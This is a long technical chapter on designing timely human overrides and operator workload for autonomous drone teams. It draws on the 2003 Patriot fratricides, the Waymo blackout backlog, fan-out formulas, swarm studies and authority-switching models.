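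## Building an override that works in time

An operator's authority to overrule a drone is useless if the command arrives after the crash. Several steps separate the first sign of trouble from a safe stop, and a delay or mistake at any of them can make the override fail.

Suppose one of the eight search drones is descending beside a house to look through its upper windows. Nobody is nearby, so the fire service's rules don't require consent. A power line crosses the garden. The drone's camera picks up a thin dark streak, which its software rates as probably a shadow. The drone puts a warning on the operator's screen and keeps descending.

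### From the first warning to handing back control

| Step | What can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the problem | The software never flags the streak, or flags it among dozens of others | No warning in the log, or one that looks like all the rest |
| The operator notices | The operator is watching another drone | The warning stays unopened |
| The operator understands | The operator also takes the line for a shadow, or confuses two drones | The operator opens the wrong camera, or dismisses the warning |
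| The operator decides | The operator hesitates, or defers to the software's rating | The operator opens the right picture but sends no command |
| The command reaches the drone | The operator selects the wrong drone, or the radio link drops | Another drone stops, or no receipt comes back |
| The drone complies and confirms | The drone accepts the command but doesn't carry it out | Its height keeps falling after the receipt |
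| The operator hands back control | The drone still believes the line is a shadow | It descends towards the same line again |

If the log records only button presses, the first four failures look the same, because each appears as the operator doing nothing. To know which step to fix, the fire service also needs to record when the warning appeared, when the operator opened it and what the picture showed.

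Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen design rules that bear on most of these steps. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of comments from practitioners. One rule is that a signal should stand out from its background and from other signals. Another is that the display must let people see when the automation is wrong about the world, even if the automation has not detected the error. For the drone, that means showing the camera picture next to the label "probably a shadow", so that the operator has a basis for disagreeing with the label.

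Understanding the situation may take longer than anything else the operator does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people and robot swarms in emergencies, describes the operator's task as interpreting as well as deciding, because the operator has to combine video, radar and predictions under time pressure. Operators who are formally in control may still be unable to understand what they are controlling.

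Jalaeian and colleagues call another of their rules "defer to people". They argue that users are responsible for what the system does, so they must be able to take full control of it. This requires an override button, but the automation also shouldn't sway people's judgement so strongly that they never think of pressing it. Their example of a failure to defer is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. A companion rule is that people need both the ability and the time to intervene.

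Responsibility is a good reason to give control to someone who can use it, but it doesn't justify the rule "defer to people" in every case. A fighter pilot who has blacked out can't use the controls, and the aircraft should pull up without the pilot's input. The rule is therefore most useful where the operator has time to respond. Jalaeian and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules still need empirical testing.

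The last steps are easier to get right. The display can put the selected drone's picture beside the stop button, so that the operator sees which drone will stop. It should also show separately when the drone has received the command, begun to obey and finished, because a button that turns green on receipt will reassure the operator even if the drone is still sinking.

Before handing control back to the drone, the operator has to correct its map. If the operator only flies it clear and releases the joystick, the drone will still try to get a view of the upper windows and still classify the line as a shadow. The display also has to show whether the operator or the drone is now flying.

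### A budget of 20 seconds

The drone descends at one metre per second. When its camera first picks up the line, it is 20 metres above the point of no return, the height below which a gust could blow its rotors into the wire. It must therefore have stopped within 20 seconds. With invented but plausible times, the override goes like this:

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the streak and warns | 2 | 2 |
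| The operator notices | 4 | 6 |
| The operator understands | 6 | 12 |
| The operator decides and presses stop | 3 | 15 |
| The command crosses the radio link | 1 | 16 |
| The drone brakes to a halt | 5 | 21 |

The drone stops one second too late, although nobody has been especially slow. The operator takes 13 of the 21 seconds. An instantaneous radio link would save only one second and leave no margin.

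| Change to the design | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The drone sees the line 5 metres sooner | 21 seconds | 25 seconds |
| The drone halves its speed when it warns | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |
| The drone pauses when it warns | 7 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The drone hovers and asks before descending | No deadline | As long as the battery allows |

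Seeing the line sooner leaves four seconds to spare. But if the operator's 13 seconds is an average, and individual responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four seconds, about one override in six will still come too late. A designer has to allow for slow responses, and the fire service can only find out how slow they are by timing its own operators. Warning from further away will probably also produce more false warnings, because a distant wire looks even more like a shadow.

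Pausing by default works much better here. The drone detects the streak and stops itself within seven seconds, and the operator then decides whether it may continue. If the drones stop for a total of 30 shadows an hour, and the operator spends 13 seconds on each, the fleet loses six and a half minutes out of eight hours of combined flying time. That is a small loss, provided the drone can hover safely where it stops.

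Requiring consent before the descent removes the deadline, but the operator may still need to stop a descent they approved, because the line may not be visible from the height at which the drone requests consent. The operator also has to attend to every request, even when the descent is safe. If each drone descends once every four minutes, the operator receives two requests a minute and spends 26 seconds of every minute answering them, before any queue builds up. The fire service should therefore use the pause for hazards that appear on the way down, whether or not the descent needed consent.

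A louder warning could cut the four seconds spent noticing. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how assertive they are. The least assertive only show information, and increasingly assertive ones highlight it, recommend an action, interrupt the user, block further work and finally take control. They advise using the least assertive display that works, because a forceful but misleading interruption can badly degrade people's performance. A warning that fills the screen might save this drone but hide the picture from another in more danger.

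### The Patriot losses of 2003

The crew of a US Army Patriot battery had about three times as long as the search operator, but that wasn't enough. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot surface-to-air missile system, has described it as having automated operations with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

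Strictly speaking this was consent, since the crew launched the missile themselves. In practice it resembled a veto. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so the crew needed a reason to refuse. They had very little with which to find one:

- **The classification was too broad.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them.
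- **The identification check failed.** The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted query, but the Tornado's transponder didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted check.
- **The crew were nearly alone.** Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
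- **They had not practised doubting the display.** Their training covered generic threats but not how to identify false alarms.

The crew had a minute, which was plenty of time to press a button, but they could not use it to learn anything new. Just waiting would probably have helped, because the Ministry of Defence judged that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting would have been a terrible choice. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The main faults were in the system and the arrangements that other people had given them.

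On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined both losses and called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and a poor match for the conditions. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amount to only one in about 20,000 sorties, but they were two of just 11 engagements. Even a tiny error rate does a lot of damage when nearly everything a system detects is harmless, as is also the case with automatic braking.

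The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic protocol. These positions are compatible if commanders can change what the battery does when its crew doesn't intervene. The battery should hold fire by default when many friendly aircraft are flying, but it may have to fire by default during a mass attack.

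Training matters because a crew can keep the formal authority to override a system after losing the practical ability to do so. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist quoted by Breaking Defense, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A general who asked for a review of the losses worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had taught the crews to trust the automation, which complicates the general's diagnosis.

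The pressure on human review has grown since then. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian program, Avengers, that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. The article warns that this validation can become a rubber stamp, and contrasts it with Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones, whose design lets them destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception.

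### Commanding one drone, several or all

The power line runs the length of the street, and two other drones are about to descend beside it. Stopping the first drone does not protect the other two, so the operator has to choose which drones to command and which commands to send.

Commanding drones one at a time is precise but slow. The effort grows in proportion to the number of drones when they work independently, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes, but sending one command to many can save much of it. If each command takes three seconds, the eighth drone receives its command after 24 seconds, when the first 20-second budget has already run out. Sending one command to all eight avoids this delay but also interrupts five searches that were going well.

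A subgroup is often the best compromise. The operator can define it by selecting individual drones or by placing a beacon, a marker on the map that nearby drones respond to. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews experiments with simulated swarms in which selection generally worked better, though its advantage shrank as swarms grew because beacons demanded less from the operator. In simple surroundings, the swarms did best with no operator influence. For a fixed hazard, such as a power line, a beacon has the further advantage that it also affects drones that arrive later.

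The operator can then choose among four kinds of command:

| Command | Use it when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Harm is close and the cause is unclear | The drone learns nothing and may resume the same plan |
| Change the goal | The drone is doing the wrong job well | It may take time to make a new plan |
| Tighten a limit | The job is right but the margin is too small | The drone may find no way to finish the job |
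| Correct a fact | The drone has misread something | The correction may itself be wrong, and it spreads |

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. A robot team misidentified disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and a human expert corrected the label through the detection screen. For the search drones, relabelling the streak as a power line and adding it to the shared map would protect the whole fleet. The operator still has to press stop before relabelling, because the first drone may not replan within its 20 seconds.

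In the Air Force satellite project described by Hobbs and colleagues, a filter called run time assurance sits between the controller and the spacecraft. It passes on actions that stay within set limits and alters those that would break them. In the prototype interface, operators can set each limit's value, switch it on or off, and drag the limits into order of priority.

Such a filter can check commands from any kind of controller, including a person, so a designer has to decide whether the operator's own override must pass through it. If it must, the operator doesn't quite have final authority. If it needn't, a hurried operator can steer into the hazard that the limit was there to prevent. An operator who relaxes a limit or switches it off could also expose unsafe behaviour in the controller that nobody had seen before. Hobbs and colleagues found that controllers trained with the filter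 came to depend on it to get them out of risky positions, unless the training penalised them each time it stepped in.

### Lost links, conflicting commands and unsafe stops

If the radio link fails, an override can't reach the drones, so each must carry instructions for that case on board. A common choice is to hover briefly in case the link recovers, then return home. This is sensible for one drone but can be dangerous for eight, because if the transmitter fails, they all lose contact together and fly back to the same spot at the same time. The fire service should give each drone a different return height and a place in the landing order.

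Links can also fail in only one direction. The operator's screen may freeze while the drone still receives commands, or the picture may stay live while commands fail to reach the drone. Each picture should therefore show how old it is, and commands should expire. An instruction to descend that was safe when the operator sent it may not be safe if the drone receives it 40 seconds later.

Conflicting commands also need a rule. For example, the operator stops all the drones, and the officer in charge, who hasn't heard, tells one to continue to the school. A safer rule is that a stop holds until someone cancels that particular stop, and the display shows both people the conflict. If the latest command took priority instead, the officer would cancel the stop by accident. Numbering the commands also prevents a delayed "continue" from overriding a newer "stop". The Überlingen crew had to settle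 such a conflict themselves in half a minute, which is a strong reason to set the rule in advance.

Stopping is the usual response to uncertainty, but it isn't always safe. A drone that stops above a crowd keeps its rotors over people. One that hovers in a helicopter's path is an obstacle, and hovering drains the battery. A drone that stops halfway through lowering a crate leaves it swinging on the cable. The stop button should put the drone in the safest state it can reach from where it is, which may mean climbing five metres first.

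A satellite can't stand still beside another one, but Hobbs and colleagues describe three substitutes for stopping. A spacecraft with a fault can enter "safe mode", where it charges its batteries and tries to regain contact with the ground. Planners can choose passively safe manoeuvres, so that if the thrusters fail, the spacecraft won't drift into its neighbour for an extended period. A satellite can also wait in a parking orbit, an ellipse around the other spacecraft that it can follow without using fuel. All three depend on choosing the approach with its possible failure in mind. A search drone could do the same by always descending along a path that it can climb back up.

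### When a command comes too early

In a swarm, where many simple robots coordinate with their neighbours, an operator can send a second command too soon as well as too late. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes neglect benevolence, the idea that a swarm may do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command so that it can settle. The survey contrasts this with neglect tolerance, which concerns how a robot's performance declines while its operator ignores it.

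Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested the idea with 21 people in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each person steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Operators could stop the robots, give them a heading, or apply spacing rules that pushed close neighbours apart and pulled distant ones back.

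The robots initially misjudged each new heading, often by tens of degrees, then corrected this by repeatedly averaging their direction with their neighbours'. Suppose three robots receive the order "north" and set off 30° to the left, 10° to the right and 50° to the right. After averaging, all three travel 10° to the right of north, which is close to the order and keeps them together. If a new order arrives before they have finished averaging, each robot makes a new error and they drift apart again.

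Every participant worked under three conditions: without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots stayed linked to one another. The delay made operators wait to see what each order had done, so they gave fewer orders and connectivity was significantly higher. Operators who applied the spacing rules after most orders also got a better-connected swarm, but it strayed further from the heading they wanted.

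Walker and colleagues see considerable support for neglect benevolence in these results. The evidence is good that frequent orders break up a swarm, but weaker that waiting longer between orders improves performance. The better-connected swarms did not find more targets than the swarms without delay, and operators who used the spacing rules often found about as many as those who rarely did. In this task, the drawbacks of holding the swarm together seem to have roughly offset the benefits.

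In *Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send the next command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to approximate that moment, and that displays showing how close the robots are to agreement can help them.

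None of this is a reason to delay an emergency stop. In Walker and colleagues' swarm, a stop turned off each robot's motors without the robots having to agree. Search drones that divide up the town among themselves need time to settle after a veto on a route, so their display could show "replanning" and discourage a second change of route until they finish, but the stop button should work throughout.

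### When control should change hands

A takeover costs attention, and so does handing control back. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model when the change is worth it. Either the human or the agent is in control at any moment, and both want to minimise the same total cost. Four quantities matter, simplified here from matrices to single numbers:

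- **D**, the extra future cost of leaving the agent in control instead of the human
- **h**, the human's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning attention to the task
- **a**, the agent's cost of switching
- **p**, the human's override propensity, meaning the probability that the human actually takes control when the agent hasn't asked to hand over.

Compared with leaving the agent in control, a human override changes the expected cost by h − p·D, because the human pays h but gains D only with probability p. An agreed handover, which always succeeds, changes it by h + a − D. Two thresholds follow:

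- Override is better than doing nothing when **D > h/p**.
- An agreed handover is better than an override when **D > a/(1−p)**.

Override is therefore best only between h/p and a/(1−p), and that range exists only if p is at least the critical propensity, h/(h+a). Banik and Hovakimyan set h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, which makes the critical propensity 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

| Override propensity | Leave the agent in control | Human overrides | Both agree to hand over |
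|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | D below 0.33 | D from 0.33 to 2.00 | D above 2.00 |
| 0.7 | D below 0.43 | D from 0.43 to 0.67 | D above 0.67 |
| 0.3 | D below 0.50 | Never | D above 0.50 |

An attentive operator should step in early and can do so without the agent's help, but the agent has to ask a distracted operator to step in. If the operator's propensity is below the critical value, Banik and Hovakimyan advise alerting the operator or making it easier to take over.

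The published rule differs slightly in the last row, where it starts the agreed handover at a/(1−p), or 0.29. But between 0.29 and 0.50, the two switching costs add up to more than the handover saves, so the model's own costs imply starting at 0.50.

The more important weakness is that the model counts the full h against the human even if the takeover never happens. That fits an operator who studies the situation and reaches for the controls too late, but not one who never looked up. If h counted only when a takeover happened, override would be worthwhile whenever D exceeded h, and that threshold would not depend on propensity.

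Propensity is also hard to measure. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the operator overrides when the agent is in control and hasn't asked for help. An operator who overrode in 12 of 40 such cases would score 0.3. But an operator supervising a drone that performs very well has few reasons to intervene, and would score as low as one who wasn't paying attention.

The model's rule for returning control to the agent is simpler. The human and the agent must both agree, and the handover is worthwhile only when the agent would do better than the human by more than h + a, or 0.5 in the example. Because control moves to the human at one value of D and back to the agent at a very different one, small changes in D don't keep switching it back and forth.

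Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a set height and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The total cost was 40.5 with their rule, 43.2 if the human always flew, and 45.6 if the agent always did. Those are reductions of 6% and 11%, although they report 35% and 47% in their conclusion. In this simulation, never switching was better than using a simple rule that a designer might easily choose, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target. That rule had the highest total cost, 55.3.

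A second control program simulated the human, with an invented propensity of 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end. The descent lasted three seconds, and control changed hands 1.8 times on average. In that time, the operator in the power-line example would not yet have noticed the warning.

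## Setting the size and structure of the team

The 20 seconds allotted for stopping a drone above a power line included four seconds for the operator to notice the warning. An operator busy with another drone may take 30 seconds to notice it. How often that happens depends on how many drones share one operator and how many of their decisions must go through that person.

### The operator as a hub

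Requiring the operator to approve every agreement between drones makes a team easy to oversee but slow. Eight drones that can all talk to one another form 28 pairs, but under this rule only the eight channels to the operator matter, and no two drones can divide up a street without the operator knowing. Two neighbouring drones could settle who searches the street between them in a single exchange, but going through the operator takes a request, a decision and two replies.

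An operator can keep final authority over eight drones that arrange their routes among themselves, provided that a command to overrule them always gets through. If the drones need the operator's consent to act, they stop working whenever the operator is busy. If they can act unless the operator vetoes it, they carry on, but the operator checks less of what they do. Too many drones therefore cause delays when consent is required and missed overrides when the operator only has a veto, and missed overrides are harder to notice than delays.

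Agents that take initiative add to the operator's workload, even when their suggestions are useful, as when a drone spots an open attic window and suggests a closer look. If each of the eight drones makes one suggestion a minute, and the operator needs ten seconds to consider each one, the operator needs 80 seconds to consider each minute's suggestions. A designer can let the drones act on minor suggestions within preset limits, as in Gillespie's scheme of authorised powers, or have each drone save up its suggestions and send only the best.

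The operator also has other work, such as taking phone reports, setting priorities and briefing the officer in charge. If managing the drones takes all of the operator's time, none is left for the judgements the operator is there to make.

### How many drones one operator can serve

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate the limit. They call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then has to spend on it:

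**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

Suppose each drone searches for 300 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. The fan-out is (300 + 30) ÷ 30 = 11. Each drone takes up one eleventh of the operator's attention, so eight drones keep the operator busy about 73% of the time, leaving about 16 seconds a minute for everything else.

Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that robots have a higher fan-out when they can run longer alone or need less time per interaction. Either doubling the drones' neglect time to 600 seconds or halving the interaction time to 15 seconds would raise the limit to 21. Adding a twelfth drone without either change would only lengthen the queue, because an operator who releases one drone every 30 seconds, for 300 seconds of work each, can have at most ten working while attending to an eleventh.

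The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. The table adds two cases where they don't. The third column comes from a standard queueing model in which running times vary randomly around 300 seconds and interaction times around 30 seconds.

| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait if requests come at random | Last drone's wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
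| 4 | 36% | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 8 | 73% | 33 seconds | 210 seconds |
| 11 | 100% | 64 seconds | 300 seconds |

With eight drones, the operator is free more than a quarter of the time, but the average request still waits 33 seconds. That is longer than the total time available for the power line, so urgent warnings have to be handled first or the drone has to pause by itself. If all eight drones send requests at once, the last request waits 210 seconds while the operator handles the other seven.

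*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) objects that the formula assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. If the operator needs ten extra seconds to get their bearings after each switch, the limit drops from 11 drones to 8.5. If each drone also raises one false alarm per run, and dismissing it takes ten seconds, the limit drops to seven, fewer than the fire service has.

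Neglect time depends on what the fire service accepts, so it isn't a fixed property of the drone either. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out how an operator could use free time to handle more robots. If the drones' marks become noticeably worse after 200 seconds and the fire service won't accept that, the fan-out is (200 + 30) ÷ 30, or fewer than eight.

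The formula also adds up each drone's demands as if the drones were independent. When drones divide the town between them, a change to one creates extra work whenever it affects its neighbours. Fan-out is therefore best used as an upper limit and a quick way to reject unworkable plans.

### One supervisor and 100 vehicles

A much larger team seems to break this limit. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, swarms of small ground and aerial robots carried out missions in mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answers the question in its title with "Yes!".

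Two commanders mostly took turns running one team's swarm with a virtual-reality headset, out of sight of the vehicles. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, which an algorithm turned into a workload score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (3.1%) were in the overload range, although Adams and colleagues give 3.2%.

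| Shift | Vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 91 real vehicles available, 74 deployed | 16% |
| 16 November, remaining time | 30 simulated vehicles added, 103 different vehicles deployed | 5% |
| 17 November, midday | Up to 125 simulated vehicles, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 6% |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders together | 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles available, 110 deployed | None (one commander measured) |

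The commanders cannot have attended to the vehicles one by one. At 30 seconds per vehicle, a fan-out of 103 would require each vehicle to run unattended for 51 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Instead, the commander launched a prepared mission plan that sent groups of vehicles to survey parts of the town. For new tasks, the commander could name a building and let a program choose suitable vehicles nearby. Vehicles planned their own paths, tried to resolve blockages themselves and flew home when their batteries ran low.

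Workload rose when this delegation failed. One commander said that when commanders had to choose individual vehicles, they were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything at a higher level. Once, the program was ready to assign real drones as well as simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came when the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles to direct but the radio network kept failing, so the number of vehicles was a poor guide to how hard the job was. Both commanders also said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, which fits the idea that a hub has to serve people as well as machines.

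The "single human" in command had help from other people, who told the commander which tasks to issue, watched over safety, changed batteries and restarted failed systems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles: a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. Its commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly.

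The workload scores also have gaps. Both commanders had helped to build the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The vehicles looked for printed markers, which are much easier to recognise than people in a flood, and the commanders didn't have to check camera pictures. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can launch and redirect about 100 vehicles, but weak evidence that anyone could catch those vehicles' mistakes, because a commander can have a comfortable workload and still miss a decision that needed an override.

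### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

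SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is more critical in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car, so nobody outside the company can calculate its fan-out.

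A ratio of staff to cars that works in normal conditions can become inadequate when conditions change. Suppose 100 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 50 minutes of staff time per hour, so two people can easily cope. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car has a question after every five minutes of driving. Two people can answer only four questions a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 25 minutes and spends more than 19 of those minutes waiting. To keep up, the company would need about ten people within minutes.

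The requests surged together because they had the same cause. A staffing plan that is based on average demand or treats each car separately doesn't account for this. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If staff answered requests in the order they arrived, a car at the front of a jam could be left waiting in the queue behind the cars it was blocking.

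The remote staff were a bottleneck even though they apparently did not have final authority over the driving. They answer questions from the car's software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo wrote in a 2024 post, *Fleet response*, that the software does not rely solely on their answers and controls the car at all times. By the company's account, the software has final authority over how a car drives and the remote staff advise, though these statements don't explain what happens when an answer conflicts with what the software would otherwise do. Waymo's managers have final authority over whether the fleet operates, and they used it that day to suspend the service and order cars to pull over.

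A car can block a street whether it is waiting for advice or for permission. Waymo described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment. It responded to the outage by giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively, which replaces thousands of separate answers with one. Similarly, if smoke made all eight drones send questions about the same street, the fire service could have the operator answer once for the whole group. It should also instruct any drone that has waited a minute over a building to move on to the next one and keep its question open.

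### Four ways to organise the drones

The fire service can change the structure of the team as well as its size. The table compares four options for the flood search.

| Structure | How the operator redirects all eight drones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Eight separate orders | Every extra drone adds to the wait |
| Plays | One order that names a play | Situations that no play covers |
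| A lead agent | One order to the lead drone | The lead drone may fail or pass on the wrong thing |
| Two operators | Four orders from each, at the same time | Confusion where their areas meet |

Direct control suits small teams and unusual problems, because the operator knows exactly which drone will do what and no program can misinterpret a general instruction. The size of the team is limited by fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control at once.

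### Delegating by plays

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) compares delegation to a sports team's playbook. A play is a named plan that everyone has learned in advance. The person in charge can call it as is or add detail, such as who takes part or which area to avoid, and the automation fills in the rest. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, likewise compares an OFFSET commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

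For the flood search, a play called "search street" might assign four drones, give each a side of the street and a height, set the minimum distance from power lines, and require consent for any descent near people. Suppose calling the play takes the operator 40 seconds and keeps the four drones busy for 300. By the fan-out formula, one operator could run eight such groups, or 32 drones. But some drones will still need individual help. If one drone run in ten ends with a problem that takes the operator 30 seconds to handle, each group needs another 12 seconds on average, and the limit falls to six groups, or 24 drones. Most of the gain from plays therefore depends on how rare these problems are.

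Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested plays in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots*. Participants played a simulated game of capture the flag with up to eight robots, which they could direct by calling plays, by placing waypoints for single robots, or by both methods. They performed best when they could use both, though their workload was slightly higher. In a further experiment, flexible control was better with four robots but not with eight. Flexibility adds work because the operator has to decide how to give each order as well as what to order.

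Plays can also make plans harder to change. One OFFSET commander complained that the interface offered no real way to amend a mission plan when new information arrived, so the commanders had to issue new orders alongside the old plan. Launching a plan took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because one wrong signal could set dozens of vehicles moving. Designers should let the operator stop or edit one part of a play and see which drones it will use before it starts.

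### Lead agents and delegation managers

A lead drone could take the operator's order, divide it among the other seven and report back. This reduces the operator's eight channels to one, but the lead drone then becomes a hub too.

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of four agents in a maze. The easiest way for all of them to get out is to follow a leader. But the agents have different roles, so the same object can mean different things to them. A red square traps the leader, for example, while an agent that collects tokens picks the square up. The leader therefore has to translate what it sees into terms the others can use. When the leader gets stuck, its followers stop too.

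Baber and colleagues suggest treating each task allocation as a contract between the agent that does the work and the agents it affects. A lead drone might assign Mill Street to one drone until 14:20, and the neighbouring drones could then plan around that assignment. If the drone was going to be late, it would have to renegotiate with them. This could spare the operator many small disputes, but the work is a proposal and does not measure how well such contracts perform.

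Their argument that people and machines should share accountability when the group fails is less convincing, because an inquiry needs a person or organisation that can answer for the failure. The fire service should therefore treat the lead drone as a relay for orders and should name the person who set its limits. It should also keep a direct link from the operator to each drone, because an override sent through a faulty leader may never arrive.

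A delegation manager goes further than a lead agent, since it decides who is in control. In Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, the manager is a program that learns by trial and error which member of a team to put in charge. It works as follows:

1. The manager gives control to one agent, either the human driver or the automated one.
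2. That agent drives until it breaks a constraint, for example by speeding or getting too close to another car.
3. The manager looks at the situation and chooses again. It may keep the same agent if the alternative looks worse.
4. It receives penalties for broken constraints, so it learns to choose agents who will rarely make it step in.

In simulated driving, some teams with a manager reached about 187% of the performance of their best member driving alone. The gain appeared when the agents were similarly good overall but had different weaknesses. When one agent was clearly better, the manager mostly learned to choose it. Fuchs and colleagues found no comparable method to test against, so they compared the manager with random choices and with teams that had no manager.

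This arrangement gives the program the change authority, in Flemisch and colleagues' terms, so the human has final authority only if they can overrule the manager. The manager also acts only after someone has broken a constraint. That may be acceptable for a car that drifts slightly over the speed limit, but a drone that has flown too close to a power line may crash before the manager can correct it.

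### Dividing authority among several operators

Adding a second operator is the most obvious way to shorten a long queue. If two operators take four drones each and all the drones request help at once, the last drone waits 90 seconds instead of 210. When requests arrive at random, the average wait is 10 seconds instead of 33. If either operator may answer any drone, that average drops to about three seconds, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a queue.

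The shared queue is faster but makes final authority less clear. Two operators may send the same drone different orders, or each may assume that the other is dealing with it. One solution is to give the operator who opens a drone's request authority over that drone until they close the request, while letting both operators stop any drone at any time. The officer in charge would settle disagreements.

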